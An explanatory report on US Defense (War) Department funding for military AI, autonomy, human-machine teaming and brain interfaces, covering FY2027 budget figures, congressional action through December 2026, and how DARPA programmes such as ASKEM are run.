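# US defence investment in military AI and human-machine teaming research

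## What does the US military fund, and through whom?

The US Defense Department pays for much of the research behind the military's equipment, including work on artificial intelligence (AI), robots that work beside soldiers, and devices that connect a computer to the brain. Some projects improve equipment that troops already use, while more speculative ones attempt things nobody yet knows how to do, because success could matter a great deal in a war. The best-known funder of speculative projects is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has no laboratories of its own and pays universities and companies to do the research.

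Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* describes this as a secondary designation under an executive order.

### How close the machine comes

Military AI, the broadest term in the field, covers any software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception, language or judgement. One everyday example, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial language models. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, described one use of it to a House subcommittee in his *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026). The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed an operations order for an exercise. Such orders had run past 2,000 pages and taken a team six to nine months to write. With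 GenAI.mil, nine writers finished in six weeks, though this comparison doesn't measure the quality of the order.

Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions in carrying out a task, without a person directing each step. Very capable software can have little autonomy. GenAI.mil, as the Corps used it, produced drafts for people to work on. The space-based interceptor in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would have considerable autonomy because it would have so little time to act. Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 19 May 2026 that the hope is to hit a hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). People would therefore have to make most of the decision beforehand.

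In human-machine teaming, a person and a partly autonomous system share a task and adjust to each other. DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) developed vehicles that drive themselves across rough ground, and Michael reported that the vehicles had worked alongside Army units on some of the most dangerous battlefield jobs. Officials use the word "teaming" more loosely. A robot that drives ahead while soldiers keep out of its way meets the stricter definition only if the robot and the soldiers adjust to each other.

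A brain-computer interface reads neural activity into a computer, sends signals into the nervous system, or does both. *Taking Neurotechnology Into New Territory*, Sanchez and Miranda's account from inside DARPA's programme, describes a volunteer named Nathan, who was paralysed in a car accident in 2004. Twelve years later, surgeons placed electrodes on the parts of his brain that control movement and touch. He could then move a robotic arm by thought and, while blindfolded, tell which of its fingers a researcher was pressing.

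The link between person and machine grows closer across these three cases. GenAI.mil is an advisory tool that produces drafts, which a person has time to read, change or discard. A RACER vehicle acts alongside people, who have to respond to its actions as they happen. Nathan's implant connects the machine to his nervous system without a screen or keyboard.

A machine's place on this scale of closeness does not determine how autonomous it is. The Golden Dome interceptor would be highly autonomous, with nobody near it. Nathan's arm is about as close to a person as a machine can get, and its only task is the one he intends, although software still has to infer that intention from his neural signals. A single system could also combine closeness with autonomy. DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme set out to build a wearable interface, and Sanchez and Miranda had in mind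 neural control of a drone as one demonstration. The user might then be closely coupled to a drone that makes many decisions autonomously.

At any distance, a lot depends on how much the person relies on the machine. Trust is calibrated when the person relies on the machine as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. For example, a driverless supply truck might handle dry tracks well but misjudge the depth of water. A sergeant who lets it drive on the track but takes the wheel at the ford has calibrated trust. A sergeant who never lets it drive trusts it too little, and one who lets it cross the ford unsupervised trusts it too much.

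Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a planner might approve an order sending a column over a bridge because an AI system drafted it, despite having a photograph from that morning that shows the bridge lying in the river.

### The budget ladder

Funding for this work comes from the defence budget's research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) section. Budget officials sort this funding by type of work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists eight categories, each with a code.

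| Code | Official name | What the money buys, in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Knowledge, with no particular product in view |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Ways to meet a known military need |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and early prototypes for trials |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes for testing in realistic conditions |
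| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering of a chosen system before production |
| 6.6 | RDT&E management support | Test ranges, upkeep and staff for the other categories |
| 6.7 | Operational systems development | Upgrades to systems in the field or approved for full production |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Software, from development through maintenance |

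Development proceeds in stages from 6.1 to 6.5. A service then buys the finished system with procurement money, a separate part of the budget, and pays for later improvements under 6.7. Categories 6.6 and 6.8 fall outside this sequence. For a prosthetic arm, 6.1 would cover a study of how neurons fire when an animal reaches for food, 6.2 would cover a search for electrodes that could pick up those signals in an amputee, and 6.3 would cover an arm for volunteers to try.

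The first three categories make up the science and technology budget, which funds most of the speculative work. That budget can shrink while the work continues under another category. Dave Tremper, who oversees the Navy's research and development, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that part of the fall in his science and technology request for fiscal year 2027 came from moving money from 6.3 to 6.4, where it fitted better. Category 6.7 covers upgrades, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it also includes the funding for classified research.

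Congress appropriates research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) money by organisation rather than by stage of development. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force each have an account, operational testing has another, and a "Defense-Wide" account covers DARPA and other bodies outside the services.

### Who pays on each rung

The services' own laboratories and research offices, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research, handle much of the early-stage research. They employ scientists and also fund them at universities. The Army, Navy and Air Force each asked for between $2.4 billion and $2.8 billion in science and technology money for fiscal year 2027. The increases went to areas other than autonomy. Chris Manning, the Army's research chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Army had taken "risk" in autonomy, meaning it had put in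 less money than it otherwise might, and would rely on commercial investment there. His Air Force counterpart, Janet Wolfson, said much the same of autonomous AI for "collaborative platforms".

DARPA works mainly on the same three stages, but for the whole department and with a different approach to risk. It describes its portfolio as high-risk, high-reward research in programmes of fixed length. Six technical offices run these programmes. The Biological Technologies Office has sponsored much of the work on brain interfaces, and the Information Processing Techniques Office handles much of the AI.

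The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) looks for products that companies have already made and helps the services adopt them, so it works around the prototype rungs and above. According to *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (Bennet, 2026), the unit used to have seven technology priorities, including autonomy, AI and "human systems", and its new director has been reorganising it around three.

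The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies AI and data infrastructure to projects at every stage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "horizontal enabler" in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). The services' programme offices are responsible for the final stages, and in Hegseth's phrase they "own the last mile".

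The new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is to coordinate the department's work on drones and other autonomous systems, may soon outspend all of these. Senator Joni Ernst put the request for it at about $55 billion for fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million, but the money has not yet been granted.

For the most advanced general-purpose AI, the department is mainly a customer. Private companies built the language models behind GenAI.mil, and Michael reported that in spring 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks. Senator Elissa Slotkin contrasted this with the atomic bomb, which the government paid for and controlled from the start. In his memorandum, Hegseth endorses buying what the market produces and keeping research money for technology that has no large civilian market. Ordinary office software seems a clear case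 for buying, and brain implants for soldiers a clear case for research funding. Autonomy falls in between, which may be why the Army and the Air Force felt able to hold back on it.

### One official over six organisations

Michael now oversees DARPA, DIU and CDAO. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that they were among six bodies consolidated under his leadership. The other three are the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in critical supply chains; the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for surprising uses of existing weapons and near-term technology; and the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges. He said the consolidation meant less duplication and more effort where the department needs it.

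The January memorandum changed less than the word "consolidated" suggests. In it, Hegseth directed that DARPA, CDAO, the lending office and the test centre should *continue* under the Under Secretary, although CDAO had moved there only recently, after Michael took office in May 2025. The memorandum also gave Michael supervision of DIU and the Strategic Capabilities Office, and replaced three coordinating committees with a single group that he chairs. His supervision of the two organisations is limited. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices*, their directors still work directly with the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, while Michael provides administrative support and aligns their work with the department's priorities.

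The shift in priorities may matter more than the organisation chart. Michael told the senators that he had cut an inherited list of 14 critical technology areas to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy, and hypersonics. Neither brain interfaces nor human-machine teaming is listed separately. He said that technologies off the list remain important, but he also told the House subcommittee that he wants short "sprints" to produce results in months rather than years.

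The Department of War memorandum requires a yearly review of each of the six organisations, so that each "earns its place through demonstrated impact on warfighting advantage". That standard fits poorly with DARPA's purpose. An office that buys finished drones can meet it within a year, but a programme on neural interfaces may produce nothing soldiers can use for a decade, if ever. Hegseth accepted that some efforts take years and promised to sustain them where the likely outcome justifies it. How much room this leaves for slow research will depend on how Michael conducts the reviews.

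### Licklider's symbiosis

The hope that people and computers might think as partners is older than most of these organisations. J. C. R. Licklider was an American psychologist who had worked on air defence and taken up computers in the 1950s. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) compares the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive or reproduce. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. His evidence, which he admitted was slight, came from tracking his own working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. In his stronger, military example, a commander who had to wait a week for a programmer and a machine to answer a question would find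 the battle over before the second step of the plan.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and machines to last. He conceded that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the symbiosis, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

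Licklider soon had money to pursue the idea. The Kennedy administration wanted better command and control of its forces, and in 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, opened an Information Processing Techniques Office with him as its first director. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, shows that he interpreted the brief freely. Eight of the first nine organisations he funded had projects related to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. The study behind the office had never mentioned time-sharing, and the systems of that date could not support the graphics that commanders would need. Licklider wanted them because he imagined a network of shared "thinking centers", and he assured his researchers that the military would eventually need the results. The ARPANET grew out of this work, carried its first signal in 1969 and became a forerunner of the internet.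 By the 1970s the agency was also funding early experiments on direct links to the brain.

In May 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that its Information Innovation Office had gone back to its old name, the Information Processing Techniques Office. The office's director, Patrick Lincoln, said that rapid advances in AI had made the fundamentals of information processing "more critical than ever". In June the renamed office published its first general call for proposals, DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), which covers AI, inherently secure computing, and the resilience of very large systems such as power grids. Under AI, the office asks for systems that troops can understand and trust, and for ways to reduce "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests", but it does not list partnership between people and machines as a separate subject.

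## How much is spent, and how much of it is speculative research?

DARPA requested $5.04 billion for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The Defense Department requested $343.7 billion for all research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). If Congress granted both requests, DARPA would receive about 1.5% of the total, half its share of two years earlier. Both figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the line-by-line table of research funding that accompanies the president's budget. More than a third of the $343.7 billion depended on a special law that, by December 2026, Congress looked unlikely to pass.

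### Requested, enacted and spent

Most research money is discretionary, which means that Congress votes on it each year in an appropriations act. Such an act normally needs some support from both parties in the Senate. In 2025 Republicans used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority, to approve roughly $150 billion in extra defence money, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to use reconciliation again, requesting $350 billion in mandatory money alongside $1.1 trillion in discretionary money.

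The R-1's 2025 column gives actual amounts. Its 2026 total combines what Congress enacted in the yearly act with the Pentagon's plan for using the reconciliation money. The 2027 column is only a request.

| $ billion | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All RDT&E | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |
| Reconciliation money within that | none | 65.5 | 124.9 |
| Science and technology (6.1 to 6.3) | 18.7 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
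| Basic research (6.1) | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| DARPA | 4.41 | 4.79 | 5.04 |

Even after Congress enacts funding, the money may take a long time to reach a laboratory or factory. The Pentagon "obligates" funds when it signs a contract or places an order, and it pays the bills later. Almost a year after the reconciliation law passed, the department had obligated only half the money in it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The 2026 column is a poor guide to actual spending by the end of that year.

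### A growing agency with a shrinking share

DARPA's share of RDT&E falls from 3.1 per cent in 2025 (4.41 ÷ 143.3) to 2.3 per cent in 2026 (4.79 ÷ 210.4) and 1.5 per cent in the 2027 request (5.04 ÷ 343.7). Each share is DARPA's total divided by the top row of the table. DARPA's budget rises by 14 per cent over the two years, before adjusting for inflation, while the whole research budget more than doubles.

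All of DARPA's 2027 request is discretionary, so it also makes sense to leave reconciliation money out of the comparison. Without it, the agency's share falls more gently, from 3.1 per cent to 3.0 and then 2.3, with nearly all of the drop in 2027.

The R-1 lists some of DARPA's missile-defence work in a separate Golden Dome fund, with $698 million for 2026 and a request of $174 million for 2027. With that work included, DARPA's total funding falls from $5.49 billion to $5.21 billion between the two years instead of rising.

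The bigger change is in what the Pentagon now counts as research. Total RDT&E rises by $133 billion from 2026 to the 2027 request, and three items account for four-fifths of the increase. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group gains $54 billion, classified programmes gain $22 billion, and a fund for strengthening the defence industry's suppliers gains $31 billion. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) earmarks $24.3 billion of that fund for critical minerals such as rare earths. Few people would call expanding the supply of these minerals research. DARPA's falling share is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon has become less willing to fund risky projects.

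No budget line is labelled "speculative", so that share has to be estimated from other categories. The science and technology budget makes up 7.5 per cent of the 2027 request, but it includes a good deal of low-risk work, such as $3.8 billion for weapons-testing technology, up from $305 million in 2025. DARPA accounts for about a fifth of that budget, or 1.5 per cent of the request, but the services' laboratories also fund research that may fail. A fair guess is that speculative research makes up between 1.5 and 7.5 per cent of the request, excluding classified lines.

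### Basic research, and three blank spaces in the Army's budget

Funding for basic research, the stage furthest from a finished product, falls by a fifth, from $2.68 billion in 2025 to $2.14 billion in the 2027 request. Some of that fall is probably an accounting effect, because the 2025 figure includes $326 million under "Defense-Wide Resources", a heading that isn't specific to any field of research and has no entry in 2026 or 2027. Excluding that amount, funding falls by 9 per cent.

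The cut is uneven. DARPA's own basic research budget rises from $358 million in 2026 to a requested $388 million, while the Army's falls from $554 million to $396 million. The Army's drop is equal to more than half of the department-wide decline between those years.

The Army also had three research lines with artificial intelligence and machine learning in their titles, one in each of the first three budget categories. They totalled $68.2 million in 2026 ($17.0 million, $13.7 million and $37.5 million), and their 2027 columns are blank.

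The Army requested no 2027 funding under those three AI headings. The blanks in the table are not printing errors, because the Army's other lines add up to exactly the published subtotals of $396.1 million for basic research, $914.0 million for applied research and $1,610.3 million for advanced technology development.

This fits Chris Manning's testimony that the Army would rely on commercial investment in autonomy, as do changes in nearby budget lines. The request for robotics development falls from $36.6 million to $20.3 million, while the request for advanced technology to shoot down small drones rises from $7.8 million to $156.5 million.

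The Army may have moved its AI research to budget lines with other names rather than stopped it, as DARPA did a year earlier. DARPA's 2025 budget had applied research lines called "Information & Communications Technology" and "Biomedical Technology". Both are empty from 2026, when new lines with titles like "Warfighting Performance" appear. Congress also tends to add research projects that the services did not request, so comparing a new request with the previous year's enacted sum usually makes a cut look deeper than it turns out to be.

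If the Army is relying on industry, industry may not deliver where the Army is one of very few customers. Companies have little commercial reason to work on a vehicle that must find its way across a shelled field while an enemy jams its navigation.

### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

Much more money goes to supplying soldiers with autonomous machines, though the sums were fairly small at first. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, an effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years for roughly $500 million a year. It fell short of that goal, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took over its work.

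In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a second effort, Drone Dominance, to acquire about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That works out at around $2,900 a drone.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had $225.9 million in 2026, all of it from the reconciliation law. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much and nearly 11 times DARPA's whole budget. Of this, $1.0 billion was discretionary. The other $53.6 billion was in the mandatory request, where the Pentagon reused the name Drone Dominance for a much larger plan.

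Research is a small part of that plan. The Department of War's overview divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea
- $14.4 billion for defences against other people's drones, at more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for a supply network, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy"
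- $4.3 billion for operators, planners, exercises and upkeep

Collaborative autonomy is the part of the plan closest to human-machine teaming. It covers the software and controls that let many machines work together, including ways for a person to give them a goal rather than a list of steps. It is only 8 per cent of the plan but would cost nearly as much as all of DARPA's work.

### Computers and language models

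The largest AI item in the 2027 request, $46.0 billion in mandatory money for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", is outside the research budget. It would fund government-owned computing in place of the clusters of AI chips that Pentagon offices have bought piecemeal. The plan includes regional computing centres at home and abroad, and containerised computers for use in the field. A smaller figure, $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of computing power, also circulates, but the overview's table of AI items has no entry with that name, so it is not safe to add the two figures.

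The R-1's defence-wide research account contains $100.5 billion in mandatory requests, and the drone plan and the industrial fund make up all but about $6 billion of that. The remainder is too small to include the $46 billion computing project, so that money must be in accounts for buying equipment or running the department.

Contracts with the companies that build the most advanced language models are far smaller. In mid-2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department later fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models. Together the four agreements could reach $800 million, about a sixth of DARPA's yearly budget, but the government pays only for the work it orders. These purchases and GenAI.mil give millions of people access to AI at relatively low cost because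 private investors have already paid to develop the models.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

By the first week of December, more than two months into the fiscal year, Congress had enacted neither the annual defence appropriations nor the requested mandatory funding.

Both chambers' appropriators disliked the split between the two. The House committee's report called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt War Department renaming* (2026). The committee passed its bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June, giving the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). That matches the discretionary request but includes none of the other $53.6 billion. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal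 2027* notes that the House's separate defence policy bill also left out the $350 billion.

In November, Senate Republicans released a draft that moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the yearly budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, spread across the services. Munitions contracts, Golden Dome and F-35 fighters take up about $56 billion of the transferred money. That leaves around $13 billion for everything else, so the draft could at best fund a fraction of the $46 billion computing plan.

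The transfer also reduces research funding. The draft provides $203 billion for research, development and testing, against a discretionary request of $218.8 billion. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* attributes cuts in research and shipbuilding to making room for the transferred items. The drones and missiles did not compete with research for the same money while they were in a separate bill. The draft would raise the Army's research funding above its request and cut the Navy's and the Air Force's below theirs.

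The separate bill now looks very unlikely to pass. In October Hegseth was still seeking roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation. ExecutiveGov treats this as an addition to the 2027 request, but the $53.6 billion was already mandatory funding, so the two figures probably refer to the same plan. Michael suggested that if Congress refused, the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones.

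Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports, and will take control in the new Congress. In early December, White House budget director Russell Vought said that reconciliation was not the path for the coming year and that the administration was looking at "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*.

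Congress faced a deadline of 11 December to avoid a government shutdown, and Legal 500 saw a growing risk of a year-long continuing resolution, which would extend the previous year's funding instead of setting new amounts. DARPA could continue to operate on its 2026 discretionary funding of $4.32 billion, about $0.7 billion less than it wants for 2027. The autonomous warfare group, whose request stands out most in the R-1, could have no yearly funding to extend, because all its 2026 money came from reconciliation, which continuing resolutions do not extend.

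Congress does not normally vote separately on agreements like those with the language-model companies. The department pays for them from broader accounts, so their funding depends on the same unfinished bill.

### Why nobody can say what "military AI" costs

Budget lines are usually named after a mission, a weapon or an office, and AI may be only one part of what they fund. A search of the Army's 2027 research lines for "artificial intelligence" would miss the software inside its missiles, radios and vehicles. Even a line that contains a great deal of AI can fail to mention it. "Alpha-1 Development Activities" grows from $646 million in 2026 to a requested $1.47 billion. Its mandatory portion is $500 million, exactly the amount that the mandatory overview gives for AI "pace-setting projects", such as automated intelligence reporting. "Multi-Domain Joint Operations" has a mandatory request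 of $2.4 billion, the same amount that the overview gives for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". These are probably the same money under different names, but the matching amounts are the only evidence.

Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion, or 17 per cent, of the 2027 research request, and the R-1 does not show how much of that is for AI. Even where the Pentagon has published a programme's name, as with AI-Enabled Deterrence, it has kept the details classified.

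The total also depends on what is included. The three mandatory items with AI in their names come to $48.9 billion. Adding the drone plan brings the total to $102.5 billion, but that includes shipping containers and drone defences. The Pentagon's own total for autonomy in its 2026 budget was $13.4 billion, most of it for vehicles. Counting this way includes a drone's wings and engine, even if a person flies it by remote control for most of its mission, but leaves out a program that helps an intelligence analyst choose which images to look at first.

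## How does a DARPA programme start, run and end?

DARPA organises its research into programmes, each with a goal, an end date and a single programme manager in charge. Programme managers often come from universities and stay for only a few years. Joshua Elliott, a particle physicist by training, was about to take leave from the University of Chicago to run a start-up when a DARPA manager he had met once invited him to apply. He held the job from 2017 to 2023 and later described it in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*.

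### The manager's idea

Candidates for programme manager pitch a programme at their DARPA interview. Elliott pitched AI tools for building scientific models. He estimated that nine in ten managers change or drop their first idea once they arrive, but he kept his, and it became the Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM) programme.

A scientific model here means a set of equations, usually written into computer code, that describes how something behaves, such as a virus spreading through a population. To add a new way for the virus to spread, another scientist has to read the code and the papers behind it, work out the model's assumptions, and then rewrite and test the code. This can take weeks. Elliott wanted software that would pull the equations out of papers and code, let an expert change them, and turn the result into a working simulation.

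According to Elliott, managers have four to six years to devise programmes, win funding for them and run them. The limit regularly brings in people with recent technical knowledge, but it also rushes them. Elliott said that managers start thinking about the next programme as soon as they have sold one, and he admitted to taking on too much. He described things "falling through the cracks" for a manager with eight programmes and fourteen technologies to hand over.

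### Seedlings and AI Explorations

A manager can first test an idea with a seedling, a small, short project that helps DARPA decide whether to pay for a full programme. In July 2018 DARPA created AI Exploration, a standard format for small tests in AI. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) capped each award at $1 million, including any money the team had to contribute. DARPA expected projects to last no more than 18 months and aimed to get from an idea to funded research in under 90 days.

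Each project was planned as a feasibility study of roughly three to nine months, followed by a proof of concept lasting another nine to fifteen. DARPA could decline to fund the proof of concept. It paid teams fixed sums as they completed agreed milestones.

To move this quickly, DARPA used "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most federal procurement rules. The two sides can negotiate the clauses, and a company does not have to adopt the government's cost accounting standards, which makes it easier for a small firm that has never worked for the Pentagon to take part. Congress allows these agreements for prototypes only under certain conditions. An agreement can qualify if such a newcomer, or a non-profit research institution, does a significant part of the work.

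Elliott's modelling idea was the subject of the first AI Exploration call, in August 2018. Under DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018), a team could receive up to $300,000 for the first six months and $700,000 for the next twelve. By the fifth month, the team had to release its first code, measure how accurate and robust its method was, and compare the method with the best alternative. DARPA would then decide whether to fund the rest of the work.

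The pilot went well, according to DARPA's *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021). Elliott reported that the tools had extended an existing epidemic model 50 times faster than experts could by hand, and had built a model in another field eight times faster. When COVID-19 arrived, the teams tried their tools on it. Researchers from Galois, a participant, helped local officials adapt national models to their area and see which best predicted demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators. DARPA was announcing the pilot's successor at the time, so it had an interest in presenting the results favourably, and it did not explain how it had measured the speed-ups.

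The fourth call, Intelligent Neural Interfaces, came out on 31 January 2019. It covered devices connected to the brain and to nerves elsewhere in the body. It had two aims, according to the text reproduced by Intelligence Community News. DARPA wanted AI that could make maintenance decisions to keep an interface reliable, and better models of neural circuits to increase the information an interface can carry.

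Proposals were due on 4 March, 32 days after the call, and the minimum was 30. If DARPA kept to its 90-day target, the winners had agreements by about 1 May. A million dollars would cover little of the work of developing a new implant and testing it in people, but it could pay for trying new software on signals from existing implants. A negative result would also have been useful, because DARPA could learn what was missing before it committed to something larger.

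By December 2021 DARPA had launched nearly 30 of these explorations.

### The eight questions

Every full programme needs answers to eight questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. The first column below lists the questions, slightly shortened from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. The answers in the last column come from DARPA's public call for one programme, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021).

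| Question | What it screens out | ASKEM's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? Use absolutely no jargon. | Vague goals in technical language | Help experts build, update and check scientific models faster |
| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Problems that somebody has already solved | Experts read papers and rewrite code by hand, slowly and with errors |
| What is new in your approach, and why will it succeed? | Ambitions with no method behind them | AI that extracts models from papers and code, as the pilot had begun to do |
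| Who cares? What difference will success make? | Clever work that nobody needs | Officials had to act on forecasts they could not check early in the pandemic |
| What are the risks? | Plans that ignore their weakest point | Tools from separate teams might not fit together |
| How much will it cost? | Goals worth less than their price | No published total; it depended on the proposals and the money available |
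| How long will it take? | Research with no end date | 42 months |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Work whose failure nobody could detect | Tests of the whole system, starting at months 18, 31 and 40 |

DARPA can approve a programme with a one-in-ten chance of success if the programme manager is candid about the risk and the benefit would be large enough.

None of the eight questions covers who will pay for the technology after the programme ends. "Who cares?" comes closest, but a general can care about the technology without having a budget to buy it.

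### Approval and the public call

The manager then has to persuade DARPA's leaders to approve the programme. Elliott told Statecraft that some directors give each technical office its own budget, while others keep one shared budget for the best programmes. With a shared budget, offices compete and have a reason to get programmes approved quickly. Once the leaders agree, the manager has a budget and wide freedom in how to use it, subject to reviews, generally once a year.

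DARPA then publishes a call for proposals. It issued the call for ASKEM on 2 December 2021 and asked for full proposals by 7 February. It excluded research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements" on existing practice.

In a typical peer-reviewed grant competition, scientists choose their own questions and a panel of other scientists scores the proposals. At DARPA, the manager chooses the question and picks the teams, and the office's leaders approve the choice of teams. DARPA may consult outside experts, but they do not make the decision. The AI Exploration notice lists three criteria in order of importance: technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, and price.

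An unusual idea therefore needs the support of only a few people, whereas a grant panel might mark it down because one or two members dislike it. But a manager's blind spots also matter more, because fewer people can correct them.

### Rival teams

DARPA divided ASKEM into four technical areas. The first three covered extracting knowledge from papers and code, building models from it, and turning the models into simulations. The fourth was a "workbench", software that would let scientists use these tools together. DARPA planned to fund several teams with different approaches in each of the first three areas, and a single team for the workbench. It announced the chosen teams in September 2022 (DARPA, 2022), and Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Chooses Research Teams to Develop Models and Simulators for Data Management* reported that there were nine.

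Backing several approaches costs more than picking a favourite, but it lets the manager compare them on the same task instead of guessing which will work. The competing teams also had to cooperate, because every tool had to plug into the workbench and DARPA scheduled two-week events for the teams to combine and test their work. The team building the workbench could not work on any other area, presumably so that it would not favour its own tools.

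DARPA supervises its teams far more closely than most grant-giving bodies. Elliott described working-group calls five times a week, day-long visits to each team, and meetings every six months with up to 200 people.

### Targets, tests and stage gates

ASKEM had two 21-month phases, each with numerical targets. Some of these targets appear below, with speeds given relative to the tools scientists already had.

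| Measure | Pilot result | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of extending a model | 10 times | 50 times | More than 200 times |
| Speed of extracting a model from papers or code | Not measured | 10 times | 50 times |
| Scientific domains covered | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Variables in an extracted model | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands |

An epidemic model with four stages of disease, eight demographic groups and 50 states would have 1,600 variables (4 × 8 × 50). The speeds are approximate, since DARPA defined "50 times" as cutting a job from weeks or months to hours or days.

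The pilot's figure of 10 for extending a model also seems inconsistent with DARPA's publicity. Four days after the call came out, DARPA published Elliott's claim that the pilot had extended an epidemic model 50 times faster. If both figures refer to the same measure, the pilot had already reached ASKEM's Phase 1 target before the programme began. The 50 may have come from one favourable test and the 10 from a more cautious overall estimate. A target's ambition is hard to judge without knowing who measured the starting point and how.

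DARPA planned to have an independent team from a federally funded research and development centre, which does research for the government, do the testing. In the first test, at month six, the testers would extract equations from code and papers by hand, and the competing teams would then do the same task with their tools. From month 18, the testers would try the complete system on new problems, such as forecasting COVID-19 up to four weeks ahead and beating the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention every week.

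DARPA sometimes makes the testers part of the programme. An earlier programme of Elliott's, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams, tried to build AI that could follow what the members of a small team believed and wanted, and coach them. He used the same call to look for the programme's other teams and for a single team to design the experiments and build the virtual game in which the AI would be tested.

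The stage gate in ASKEM came between the two phases. Each team had to price Phase 2 as a separate option in its proposal, and DARPA then decided whether to exercise that option based on the team's progress and available funding. If DARPA did nothing, the funding stopped, whereas an ordinary research grant tends to run to its end unless something goes badly wrong.

The manager still had plenty of discretion at the gate. A team that met every target could lose its funding because the budget was short, and the call for proposals did not require DARPA to drop a team that missed a target.

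### Changing course

Managers can also change a programme between gates. In one of his programmes, Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that used older language-processing methods to search documents for causes and effects. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of what his teams had built with a language model trained further for the task. On the first attempt, it worked as well as the old software, and in some cases much better.

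Elliott counted this as a technical failure because he had not foreseen how quickly the field would move. It is also a good argument for giving managers wide discretion, since a manager bound to the original plan might have spent the remaining money finishing software that was already obsolete.

He told Statecraft that DARPA expects a high fraction of its programmes to fail if it is taking enough risk, but that very few fail completely. Most that miss their goal still advance the field in some way. By that generous standard, a programme can count as partly successful even if nobody uses what it built.

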